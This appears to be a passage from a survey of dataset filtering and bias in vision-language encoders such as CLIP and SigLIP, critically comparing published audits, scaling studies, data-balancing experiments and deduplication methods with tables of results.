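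### Whom text filters remove

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 with and without its blocklist. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%. It removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier assigned to African American English and 32% of those it assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it assigned to White-aligned English.

These rates depend on a classifier trained on tweets. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language to check C4 texts that the same classifier had labelled as that dialect. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts where the classifier was 50–60% confident, but in only 23% of those where it was over 90% confident. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% figure therefore covers a good deal of text that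 isn't in the dialect. Still, all 17 grammatical constructions that a separate tool detects, such as "he be driving", became rarer after blocklist filtering, so the direction of the result seems right.

Deas and colleagues found that text labelled African American makes up 0.11% of C4 without the blocklist and 0.07% with it, so the blocklist isn't the main reason for the shortage. The share was never above 0.18% in the other large corpora they examined. They suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than filtering, since everyday speech rarely appears on the web pages that developers collect.

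In tests of 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality, 13 gave lower scores to African American text than to White Mainstream English. Length may explain part of this gap, because the White Mainstream English texts were about 50% longer on average, and longer pages tend to score higher.

Gururangan and colleagues studied the writers' circumstances instead of their dialect. They scored articles from US high school newspapers with their copy of the GPT-3 quality filter and matched 968 schools to census data. Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas had higher average scores. Each effect was modest. Doubling local home values raised the average score by about one percentage point, as did a rise of 17 points in the share of adults with a degree. Together, the published coefficients imply that a school in a fully urban county, with home values four times as high and a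 share of adults with degrees 34 points higher, would score about 11 points above a rural one.

Subject matter had a larger influence on the filter's scores. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. The filter also gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news sites, and low scores to prize-winning poetry and plays. All the school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools. Much of the social effect might come from what students in different places write about, or how formally they write.

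Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, also found that topic had the most influence on what filters removed, on a much larger scale. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the creators' stated occupations and locations, and tested ten filters on another page from each site. A common set of rules removed 47% of pages about women's fashion but 19% of those about law. A copy of the GPT-3 filter gave high scores to pages from journalists and game developers and low scores to pages from estate agents and home inspectors. Pages from people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on average.

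All the filters removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals' pages. The rules, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse, because organisations can pay for editing.

Region mattered most for the language filters. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Many Asian websites sold equipment, a topic with low scores everywhere, but Asia still had the lowest scores after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for topic and length. Some pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but contained names that the filter mistook for foreign text. The true gap may be wider, because the study included only pages that one language filter had already judged more likely than not to be English.

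Filters can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. In C4, pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to contain a blocked word than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters for this effect. A list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It also flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. A list of slurs flagged a slightly smaller share of the transgender mentions (3.5%) than of the cisgender ones (5.7%).

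Stranisci and colleagues calculated these figures only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they show why the filters flagged sentences about a group, but not how often. Suppose the filters flag 10 of 100 sentences about one group, 8 of them for sexual words, and 40 of 100 about another, 20 of them for sexual words. The rates calculated this way would be 80% and 50%, although the word list removes more than twice as many sentences about the second group.

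Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. That figure is probably too high for flagged text in general, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

### The case for filtering

The strongest reason to filter a dataset is to remove material that is illegal to possess. Hong and colleagues report that Thiel identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the five-billion-pair successor to LAION-400M, and that the dataset went offline in December 2023. Thiel's methods included matching the digital fingerprints of images against those of known abuse material. LAION's classifier for explicit content had missed some of the images. Fingerprint matching finds only images that someone has already identified. But because it doesn't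 classify images by subject, it is unlikely to remove a group's ordinary photographs by mistake.

Explicit material also gets past ordinary filters. In a sample of about 400,000 CommonPool pairs that had passed DataComp's own filter for explicit content, Hong and colleagues found 211 with sexually explicit captions, which suggests there are between 6.3 and 7.2 million in the full 12.8 billion. Only 11 of the 211 (5%) passed the CLIP filter, far below the usual pass rate of 30%. A filter that makes a dataset less representative can therefore still remove much of the explicit material that an earlier filter missed.

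Filtering can also protect the groups it seems to exclude. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of the documents mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" that C4's blocklist had removed. Only 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were free of offensive or sexual content. A model trained on all of these documents would have seen more discussion of same-sex marriage, but also much more pornography beside the word "lesbian", which could strengthen a harmful association. The blocklist also reduced the share of C4's African American texts that Deas and colleagues' annotators considered stereotyped or unfit for a language model to produce. The annotators still considered about a quarter of the remaining texts stereotyped, although they agreed little about which ones.

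There are also less contentious reasons to filter data. *Into the LAIONs Den* cites an estimate that nearly 30% of LAION-2B-en consists of duplicates. Web crawls contain many navigation menus, spam pages and captions that don't describe their pictures. DataComp's best baseline included CLIP filtering. Lucy and colleagues add that some authors would rather not have their work in a training set.

These arguments support some filters much better than others. Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists because a word's meaning depends on who uses it and why. Fewer than a third of the documents that C4's blocklist removed belonged to clusters of mainly sexual text, and others concerned medicine, science or law. A filter that evaluates the whole passage could in principle keep such documents, but most of the newer filters that Deas and colleagues tested also scored African American text lower.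 Even a better filter can't restore text missing from the crawl, so developers who want more of a group's ordinary speech may have to collect it deliberately.

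## Comparisons across many public models

An audit of a dataset can show whose pictures a filter removed, but not whether an encoder trained on the remaining pictures is more biased. Running the same tests on models that developers have already released, and looking for patterns in the results, takes much less compute than retraining CLIP on every version of a dataset. OpenCLIP's repository makes this fairly easy because it hosts nearly two hundred models from different developers. However, each developer chose the data, the network and the training settings as a set, so these tend to vary together.

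### What regression can and cannot separate

Regression estimates how much a score changes with one feature of a model while the other features stay the same. Suppose a small network trained on dataset A has a bias score of 0.2, and a large network trained on dataset B has a score of 0.5. The difference of 0.3 could come from the data, the size or both, and these two models alone are not enough to determine how much comes from each. If a small network trained on B had a score of 0.4, a regression would attribute 0.2 to the data and 0.1 to size. This split assumes that the data have the same effect in small and large networks. Testing that assumption would require a fourth model, a large network trained on A.

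Public models cover only some of these combinations. Google trained the SigLIP models on its own dataset, WebLI, and with a different loss from CLIP's. A regression that compares WebLI with LAION therefore also compares the two losses, and adding more SigLIP models trained on WebLI wouldn't separate the effect of the data from that of the loss. Dataset size is also hard to isolate. If the regression controls for dataset family, we can estimate the effect of size only from families that come in several sizes, such as LAION-400M and LAION-2B.

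### Association tests on 131 models

The largest study of association bias in CLIP models is *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025). It covers 131 models with 55 architectures and 26 training datasets. Ghate and colleagues ran 26 association tests on each model, using WEAT's effect size $d$. The tests compare flowers with insects, musical instruments with weapons, European Americans with African Americans, women with men, and young people with old people. Each test measures which of the two lies closer to pleasant words or pictures. The groups and the attributes can each be text or images, which gives four combinations.

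A positive $d$ means that the first member of each pair is closer than the second to the pleasant items, the direction the researchers expected from studies of people. For gender, it means that women are closer to the pleasant items than men are.

They then fitted a mixed-effects regression, which combines effects shared by all the tests with effects specific to one type of test. For model $i$ and test type $j$,

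$$d_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\mathrm{data}(i)} + \beta_{\mathrm{arch}(i)} + \beta_P \log P_i + \beta_N \log N_i + u_j + v_j \log P_i + w_j \log N_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $P_i$ is the number of parameters and $N_i$ the number of training pairs. The terms $u_j$, $v_j$ and $w_j$ let the average score and the effects of size differ between test types. The regression did not converge with every dataset and architecture entered separately, so the researchers grouped both into families. The table shows how much higher $d$ was for each dataset family than for CC12M, a set of 12 million pairs.

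| Dataset family | How developers selected the pairs | Difference in $d$ from CC12M (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| DFN | Learned filtering network | 0.61 (0.38 to 0.84) |
| CommonPool | Web crawl, with several filtered versions | 0.40 (0.19 to 0.61) |
| WebLI | Filtered multilingual web pages | 0.39 (0.15 to 0.63) |
| DataComp | Filtered from CommonPool | 0.36 (0.15 to 0.57) |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | Query list with a cap per query | 0.35 (0.16 to 0.54) |
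| LAION | CLIP similarity threshold | 0.33 (0.13 to 0.54) |
| MetaCLIP | Metadata balancing | 0.31 (0.10 to 0.53) |
| YFCC15M | Flickr photographs with usable text | 0.23 (0.03 to 0.44) |

The differences between architectures were much smaller, at most 0.16, and none were significant at the paper's threshold of 0.01. The number of parameters had almost no effect. Ghate and colleagues conclude that the choice of dataset is the strongest predictor of bias, and that filters designed to improve performance tend to be associated with more bias.

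The evidence that the dataset plays a large role is stronger than the evidence about filtering. CC12M is an unusual baseline because it is the smallest dataset in the study and its makers replaced people's names with a generic token. Ghate and colleagues chose it because they expected it to produce the least bias. Every other family differs from it in several ways besides filtering, and the intervals don't test whether those families differ from one another.

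The comparison closest to a test of filtering points slightly the other way, since DataComp has a lower coefficient than CommonPool, the pool it came from. But this comparison is also confounded, because some of the CommonPool data was filtered too. A copy of OpenCLIP's model list on Hugging Face shows that several CommonPool models were trained on filtered versions of the pool, and *DataComp* (2023) reports that even the full pool had passed a safety filter. The evidence against performance-driven filtering therefore comes mainly from DFN.

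The intervals are probably also too narrow. The regression uses 3,406 scores from only 131 models, and it has no term for a model that scores high on many tests by chance, so it treats that model's 26 scores as independent evidence.

The effect of dataset size is unsettled. Its coefficient had a p-value of 0.037, which is above the paper's significance threshold but below the more common 0.05. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, a study of 43 CLIP models, found human-like judgements of invisible traits such as trustworthiness only in models trained on the largest dataset. Berg and colleagues had earlier compared nine models and linked larger datasets to less bias.

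### Association bias and accuracy

The "downstream performance" in the title of Ghate and colleagues' paper is accuracy on VTAB+, a collection of 35 zero-shot tasks that range from recognising ImageNet's categories to grading eye disease. A positive correlation means that models with a higher $d$ were more accurate, but it doesn't show whether their errors fell more heavily on one group.

| Test | Average $d$ (standard deviation) | Significant correlations with accuracy |
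|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 1.34 (0.45) | 0.44 to 0.69, in all four combinations |
| Instruments and weapons | 1.49 (0.39) | 0.71 to 0.82, in all four combinations |
| European and African Americans | 0.25 (0.55) | 0.35, with images only |
| Women and men | 0.36 (0.46) | −0.51 with images of people and pleasant or unpleasant words; −0.27 with text only |
| Young and old people | 0.01 (0.74) | None reported |

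The strong correlations all come from tests without people. This is unsurprising, because a model that understands pictures better should also be better at associating flowers with sunsets and weapons with explosions. Among the tests on social groups, only the one for race in images shows a positive correlation. More accurate models associated women less strongly with pleasantness. Ghate and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards men, but since the average association is positive, many of these models may just be closer to neutral.

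This also affects the regression, which gives each dataset one coefficient for all 26 tests. Eight of the tests involve no social group. A dataset that raised $d$ by 1 on those eight and had no effect on the other 18 would have a coefficient of 8/26, or 0.31, about the same as MetaCLIP's. Any increase in $d$ also counts as more bias in this regression. In the image test for age, the average model places old people closer to pleasant pictures, so a rise from −0.5 to 0 would mean the association had disappeared. A separate regression on the absolute value of $d$ for the social tests would be more informative.

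### Worst-group accuracy of 194 models

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) measured errors instead of associations. They tested 194 models from OpenCLIP, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, on two datasets designed to expose shortcuts.

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model must decide whether a person's hair is blonde. Few of the blonde people are men, and models typically perform worst on this group. In UrbanCars, the model must distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. Each image shows a car pasted onto an urban or rural background beside an object such as a traffic light or a cow. A model that relies on the background will mistake a pickup in a city for an urban car. Only CelebA involves a demographic attribute, so UrbanCars tests whether a model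 uses shortcuts but not whether it treats groups of people differently.

Sarridis and colleagues ranked the models by size and by accuracy, then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Feature of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
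| Number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The general pattern held with rewritten text prompts. ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracy between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

Developers tend to use their best data for their largest models, so the correlations for size also reflect the effect of better data. To separate the two, Sarridis and colleagues found 11 sets of models that share a training dataset, model family, image resolution and patch size but differ in network size. Within these sets, they compared a larger model with a smaller one 26 times. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of the 26 comparisons, by an average of 2.6 points. On CelebA, it was worse in 16, and the average change was −0.6 points. Size had a correlation of 0.48 with CelebA results across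 all models, but larger models did slightly worse on average when the training data were the same.

On UrbanCars, the larger model lost 4.2 points on average, though it did better in 12 comparisons, worse in 13 and the same in one. The average decline comes entirely from SigLIP models. The larger model lost 14.9 points on average in the nine SigLIP comparisons and gained 1.5 in the other 17. Increasing size seems to have hurt this family in particular, and the comparisons give no reason to expect the same of CLIP models in general.

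Architectural details can also matter. In seven matched comparisons, larger image patches lowered accuracy by an average of 6.8 points on UrbanCars but raised it by 1.6 points on CelebA. Ghate and colleagues' finding that architecture has little effect on associations may not extend to worst-group accuracy.

### The 25-point difference between datasets

Sarridis and colleagues claim that curation can raise worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points. On UrbanCars, models trained on a curated dataset called DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, a dataset of similar size that they describe as unfiltered. On CelebA, the only test that involves people, there was almost no difference between the same two groups of models, which averaged 78.0% and 77.7%.

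The UrbanCars figure doesn't isolate curation either. The two averages cover different networks, and within the CommonCrawl group one model scored 26.8% and another 70.8%. DFNDR-2B also adds to its filtered web data. It follows the method of *MobileCLIP* (2023), which stores machine-written captions and the vectors of several strong CLIP models with each image for a new model to learn from. *MobileCLIP2* (2025) describes further improvements to those captions. DFN-2B, which has the filtering without these additions, averaged only 62.8% on UrbanCars.

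It is also doubtful that CommonCrawl-2.5B is unfiltered. OpenCLIP's documentation page *list pretrained* attributes the models labelled "fullcc" to MetaCLIP, whose developers use metadata to balance their data. These are probably the models that Sarridis and colleagues counted as CommonCrawl-2.5B, and if so, the 25-point difference is between two curated datasets.

The paper's results for two standard CLIP networks, B/16 and B/32, allow a fairer comparison because each network stays the same while its training data change. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

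| Training data | UrbanCars, B/16 | UrbanCars, B/32 | CelebA, B/16 | CelebA, B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 51.2 | 29.6 | 72.2 | 75.8 |
| LAION-400M | 66.4 | 52.0 | 77.4 | 81.9 |
| LAION-2B | 67.2 | 66.0 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| DataComp-1B | 61.2 | 70.4 | 75.6 | 72.2 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 70.8 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

The supposedly unfiltered dataset does well on UrbanCars, beating LAION-2B with both networks. On CelebA, LAION-2B beats the more strictly filtered DataComp-1B by 5.5 and 8.1 points. The data clearly matter, since the figures for B/32 on UrbanCars range from about 30% to 70%, but the most heavily filtered data have no consistent advantage.

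Worst-group accuracy also doesn't reflect how well a model does on the other groups. A model with 78% accuracy on every group gets the same score as one with 78% accuracy on blonde men and 95% on every other group.

### Growing LAION from 400 million to two billion pairs

OpenCLIP includes models that share an architecture but were trained on either LAION-400M or LAION-2B, so comparing them removes some of the confounding. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested such models on the Chicago Face Database, which contains standardised photographs of 597 people who reported their own race and gender, all wearing identical grey T-shirts. For each face, the model chose among eight labels: "human being", four animal labels, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows how often models trained on each dataset chose "criminal" for men.

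| Network | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 99% → 80% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% | 89% → 10% |
| B/16 | 89% → 49% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% | 42% → 10% |
| L/14 | 12% → 77% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% | 0% → 29% |

More data made the label rarer in the two smaller networks and much more common in the largest, L/14. In L/14, the probability rose by 65 percentage points for Black men, to about six times the earlier rate, and by 69 percentage points for Latino men. The paper's summary gives these increases as 65% and 69%.

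For Black men, the larger dataset mostly replaced one insulting, crime-related label with another. In L/14, the share labelled "suspicious person" fell by 65 percentage points as "criminal" became more common, and the share labelled "human being" rose by 1 point. The change was worse for White women, whose share labelled "human being" fell by 56 points.

The effect on racial disparity depends on the measure. In B/32, the gap between Black and White men widened from 10 points to 46, although both rates fell. In L/14, the gap widened from 4 points to 16, but the ratio of the two rates fell from 1.5 to 1.3, which on its own would suggest that the model had become fairer.

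Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, used a measure based on ratios. If a model gives a label to shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of two groups, the skew is

$$S_{A,B} = \frac{|p_A - p_B|}{\min(p_A, p_B)}$$

One study compared two CLIP models and four OpenCLIP models on FairFace and on PATA, a set of photographs of people in everyday scenes. The labels concerned crime, communion (traits such as warmth) and agency (traits such as competence). The study reports 24 skews for the effect of dataset size, covering two networks, two sets of photographs, two attributes and three kinds of label. When LAION grew from 400 million to two billion pairs, 14 of these skews rose and 10 fell, although the paper states that every measure of bias got worse. The clearest sign of harm is that racial skew for crime labels rose in three of four cases.

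Even that result is fragile, because the skew is unstable when a label is rare. Rates of 1% and 4% give a skew of 3, while rates of 31% and 34% give about 0.1, although both pairs differ by three points. The choice of test can also evidently matter more than the choice of training data. The large OpenCLIP models assigned crime labels to only 3% of FairFace images with either dataset, but Birhane and colleagues found rates of up to 77% for the same network and training datasets when they used different photographs and a list with only one harmless label for a person.

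Al Sahili and colleagues also compared models trained on OpenAI's data with models trained on LAION-400M. According to their abstract, LAION reduces gender bias and increases racial bias. Their figures for crime labels appear to show the opposite. With LAION, gender skew was higher in three of four comparisons and racial skew was lower in three of four.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the number of pairs. LAION also used a slightly lower similarity threshold for LAION-2B than for LAION-400M, and *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) found more hateful captions in the larger dataset. OpenCLIP's developers also trained for longer on LAION-2B, with about 32 billion pairs for the L/14 model, counting repeats, compared with about 13 billion for the LAION-400M version. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that other labels or prompts could easily reverse their results, and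 that batch size and training length probably played a part.

### Does filtering for performance increase bias?

Ghate and colleagues associate DFN with the most bias, while Sarridis and colleagues rank models trained on DFN data among the most robust. Both findings can be true of the same model. It could score well on UrbanCars because it recognises a pickup against any background, and still show bias on the association test because it places photographs of White people closer to pleasant pictures than it places those of Black people.

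Better filtering might even raise $d$ without moving the groups further apart. $d$ is the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores, so it increases when an encoder's vectors become less noisy. Suppose two groups of equal size have average association scores 0.02 apart, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.04. Then $d$ is about 0.49. If cleaner training data halved that standard deviation to 0.02, $d$ would rise to about 0.89 with the averages still 0.02 apart. This could explain part of DFN's high coefficient. The explanation fits the results for flowers and instruments better than those for social groups, where accuracy and $d$ were mostly unrelated.

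Gender is the only demographic attribute that both studies cover, and their findings on it largely don't conflict. More accurate models had weaker gender associations in two of Ghate and colleagues' four combinations. In Sarridis and colleagues' data, more accurate models also tended to do better on CelebA, with a rank correlation of 0.68. But this doesn't show that filtering helps, since models trained on DFN-2B averaged 73.3% on CelebA and those trained on LAION-2B averaged 76.0%. The robustness study has no results on race or age to compare with the association tests.

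Curation also has no single effect, because the term covers many different procedures. MetaCLIP is also curated, but its coefficient in the association tests was about half of DFN's, and its 400-million-pair version averaged 47.5% on UrbanCars, compared with 62.2% for LAION-2B. *FairDeDup* (2024) trained CLIP-style models on LAION-400M with and without near-duplicate images, and found that removing the duplicates alone strengthened some biases and weakened others.

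## Experiments that change the pretraining data

Researchers can remove most of this confounding by training the same network several times and changing only the data. If every model sees the same number of examples, a difference that persists across training runs must come from the data. Each comparison needs at least two full training runs, so these experiments are rare for large encoders. Google has run several such experiments on WebLI, its private collection of ten billion image-text pairs in many languages.

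### Balancing men and women across occupations

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 CLIP models, most of them on a billion pairs each, to find out whether balanced data produce a less biased model. Besides association bias, they studied representation bias, their name for the distance between a group's share of the data and a target share. If $s_k$ is 1 for images of group $k$ and $\pi_k$ is the target, the representation bias of a dataset is

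$$\max_k \left|\,\pi_k - \mathbb{E}[s_k]\,\right|$$

To apply the measure to a model, the researchers replaced $s_k$ with $f_k(x)$, the probability that the model assigns to group $k$. They measured this bias in CLIP by having it choose between "man" and "woman" for thousands of ImageNet pictures. Few of these pictures show a person, so a model without this bias should have no preference on average. For association bias, they compared how strongly CLIP linked each occupation with men and with women.

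Their algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), reduces both biases by giving each example a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, which is its chance of staying in the dataset. For every group $k$ and label $r$, the weights should satisfy

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k - \pi_k)\,y_r]\,\right| \leq \epsilon_D, \qquad \left|\,\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k - \pi_k)]\,\right| \leq \epsilon_R$$

where $y_r$ is 1 if the example has label $r$, and $\epsilon_D$ and $\epsilon_R$ are small tolerances. The second constraint brings each group to its target share of the whole dataset. The first does the same among the examples with each label.

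Suppose a dataset has 500 photographs of men and 500 of women, and 80 of its 100 doctors are men. The target share is one half, so $s_k - \pi_k$ for the group "men" is 0.5 for a man and −0.5 for a woman. If every weight is 1, the sum over the doctors is $0.5 \times 80 - 0.5 \times 20 = 30$, which violates the first constraint. A weight of 0.25 for the male doctors brings the sum to zero. The men then have less total weight than the women, so the women who are not doctors need a weight of 0.875.

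| Photographs | Number | Weight | Expected number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctors | 80 | 0.25 | 20 |
| Female doctors | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Other men | 420 | 1 | 420 |
| Other women | 480 | 0.875 | 420 |

Balancing changes the share of doctors from 16% of the men and 4% of the women to 4.5% of each group. It keeps 880 of the 1,000 photographs, the most these constraints allow, but removes 60 of the 100 doctors. On the real data, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues could keep 90% of the examples.

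Real photographs carry several labels at once, so nobody could work out the weights by hand. M4 processes the examples one at a time, raising the penalty on any constraint that the current weights violate while keeping the weights as even as possible. If the constraints conflict, it finds a compromise.

The researchers compared three versions of the data, the original and two altered by M4. In the first altered version, M4 balanced perceived gender and removed its correlation with occupations. In the second, it also removed the correlation between gender and about 40 proxies, which are objects such as briefcases, tools and computers that might link a gender to a job. They included proxies because a model could still associate pilots with men after balancing if cockpits look like machines and machines appear beside men elsewhere in the data.

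Both balanced versions reduced representation bias, and the proxies helped most in models that had long vectors and were trained for a long time. This makes sense, because the test uses pictures of objects, and a model that has not learned to connect tools with men is less likely to answer "man" when it is shown a hammer. Training on more of the original data brought little improvement.

Balancing also reduced association bias on FairFace, UTKFace and MIAP, but it was less effective when proxies were included. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think this is because M4 can't satisfy all the constraints at once, so those on the 40 extra objects compete with those on the occupations the test measures. They add that balancing an incomplete list of proxies can, in theory, strengthen the dependence it was meant to remove.

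The balanced models recognised gender about as well as the others, with no statistically significant difference. Balancing therefore weakened the link between gender and occupation, but the vectors still encoded gender. Most users of a photo search would want this result.

The largest test compared SigLIP models trained with and without balancing on ten billion examples from a quality-filtered part of WebLI. The researchers drew one photograph of a man and one of a woman at random and had each model choose which showed a person in a given occupation, such as a nurse. The table gives the largest difference across occupations between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

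| Test photographs | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

On FairFace, balancing reduced how often the model chose the favoured gender for its worst occupation from about 69% of pairs to 65%. The balanced data included the proxies, so a version without them might have done better. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but isn't enough to make a model's behaviour fair.

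### The order of the data

Balancing the data from the start does not help someone who has downloaded a finished encoder. To test whether balanced data still help late in training, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues split training into two stages and switched datasets between them. The balanced data came first in some runs and last in others, and made up either 10% or 90% of training.

Representation bias depended on the data the model saw last, even when those data made up only the final tenth of training. Association bias depended on how long the model trained on balanced data, with little effect from whether those data came first or last. Brief fine-tuning on balanced data should therefore correct a general preference for "man" but leave most of the link between men and "doctor" in place. The researchers recommend balancing the data from the start.

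They don't explain the difference. A general preference for "man" may depend mostly on where the vectors for two words lie, which a brief phase of training can shift, while each occupation has its own association. The experiment also has no runs between 10% and 90%, so it shows that more balanced training means less association bias, but not how much balanced training is enough.

### Why balancing changed accuracy

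Balancing made CLIP slightly better at classifying images but worse at matching images with captions. Both effects were highly significant ($p < 10^{-5}$) but had little to do with bias. M4 had removed many pictures of people, so an object detector assigned the label "adult" about 25% less often. Most of the classification tests contain few people, whereas about 40% of images in COCO, a standard captioning dataset, have captions that mention a person. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reproduced both effects by dropping pictures of people at random instead of balancing the data.

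A developer can avoid much of this loss in performance by keeping the pictures and replacing words such as "female" and "gentlemen" in the captions with neutral ones. With SigLIP and filtered data, the loss disappeared. ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO images with a correct caption among the top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. The researchers changed the model and the data quality together, so it is unclear which change caused the improvement.

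### Removing near-duplicates

Many web pictures are copies of one another or show almost the same thing, and developers delete the extras to save computation. SemDeDup, a popular method, first turns every image into a vector with an existing CLIP model. Comparing all pairs of images in LAION-400M would take about $1.5 \times 10^{17}$ calculations, so it sorts the vectors into 50,000 clusters and compares only images in the same cluster. Images whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold count as duplicates, and SemDeDup keeps only the one furthest from the centre of the cluster.

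Two photographs can be duplicates in this sense even if they show different people, such as two doctors in similar poses, so the choice of which to keep can change who appears in the data. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues base that choice on demographics. They wrote captions for 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity, and averaged the text vectors of each combination's captions into one vector. Within each cluster, their method tracks the average similarity between the images kept so far and each of these vectors. From the next set of duplicates, it keeps the image most similar to the vector with the lowest average. For example, if the doctors kept so far are least similar to the vector for older women, the method next keeps the duplicate most similar to that vector.

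The method treats each cluster separately, so a surplus of female nurses can't make up for a shortage of female doctors. But if the clustering has put male and female dancers in different clusters, the method has no women to choose from in the men's cluster. The method also averages raw similarities, so a caption whose vector lies far from photographs in general could count as underrepresented in every cluster.

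Slyman and colleagues trained the same CLIP network separately on all of LAION-400M that they could still download, on the half that SemDeDup kept, and on the half that FairDeDup kept. They tested the models on FACET, a set of photographs of people labelled with 52 occupations and activities. The table shows the difference between groups in the percentage of people recognised correctly, first averaged over these classes and then for the class with the largest difference.

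| Groups compared | All data, average / worst | SemDeDup, average / worst | FairDeDup, average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine appearance | 10.4 / 30.3 | 11.3 / 34.6 | 10.9 / 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin | 10.0 / 35.4 | 11.2 / 34.2 | 10.5 / 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger | 6.3 / 26.8 | 5.9 / 23.0 | 7.5 / 22.5 |
| Middle-aged and older | 9.8 / 25.2 | 9.6 / 24.8 | 8.7 / 15.3 |

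Ordinary deduplication with SemDeDup widened the gender gap and had mixed effects on the other gaps. FairDeDup had smaller gaps than SemDeDup, except for the average gap between middle-aged and younger people. When the models ranked FairFace photographs by descriptions such as "smart person", FairDeDup again did better than SemDeDup on gender and race, but results for age were mixed. Models trained on the half of the data that either method kept lost almost no accuracy on ImageNet.

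A difference in training length weakens the comparison with the full dataset. All the models were trained for 16 passes over their data, so those trained on half the data had half as much training, and association bias in CLIP tends to grow with longer training. Comparing the two halves avoids this problem, but the results appear to come from one model per dataset, so differences of less than a percentage point could easily be chance.

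Deduplication may change the demographic makeup of the data only modestly. In a smaller test, Slyman and colleagues deduplicated FACET itself, where the groups are known. SemDeDup lowered the share of people outside the largest gender group from 32.9% to 31.9%, and FairDeDup lowered it to 32.3%. The difference was consistent over ten repetitions, but a shift of that size seems too small to produce the ten-point drop for older people in the last row of the table. LAION-400M may contain more duplicates, which would give the method more to choose from.

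### English-only captions

Many developers keep only image-text pairs with English captions, or use a CLIP filter that favours them. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this filtering by training SigLIP models on three versions of WebLI: the English pairs alone, pairs in all languages, and the same multilingual pairs with every caption machine-translated into English. They trained three models per version, each on ten billion examples.

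The evaluation used Dollar Street; GeoDE, which contains photographs of 40 kinds of object from six world regions; and a set of landmarks from 84 countries. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
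| Guessing the country of a GeoDE photograph | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |

The English-only models did best on ImageNet, the test that developers usually report, and worst on everything else. They sometimes mistook landmarks for ones in English-speaking countries, labelling the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto, for example.

Pretraining on translated global data instead of English-only data raised average accuracy on Dollar Street slightly, with larger gains in poorer homes. With English-only data, accuracy was 29.9% in homes earning up to $200 a month and 62.4% in the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. Translated global data narrowed the gap to 27.4 points. Accuracy rose on photographs from Africa and South America and fell on those from Europe and North America.

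Translation matters here because the test labels are in English. Without it, the multilingual models were barely better than the English-only ones on Dollar Street and GeoDE. But with a linear probe, which uses only the image vectors, the models trained on either kind of global data are far ahead (last row of the table). The encoder had evidently learned something from the images that the tests with English labels didn't detect.

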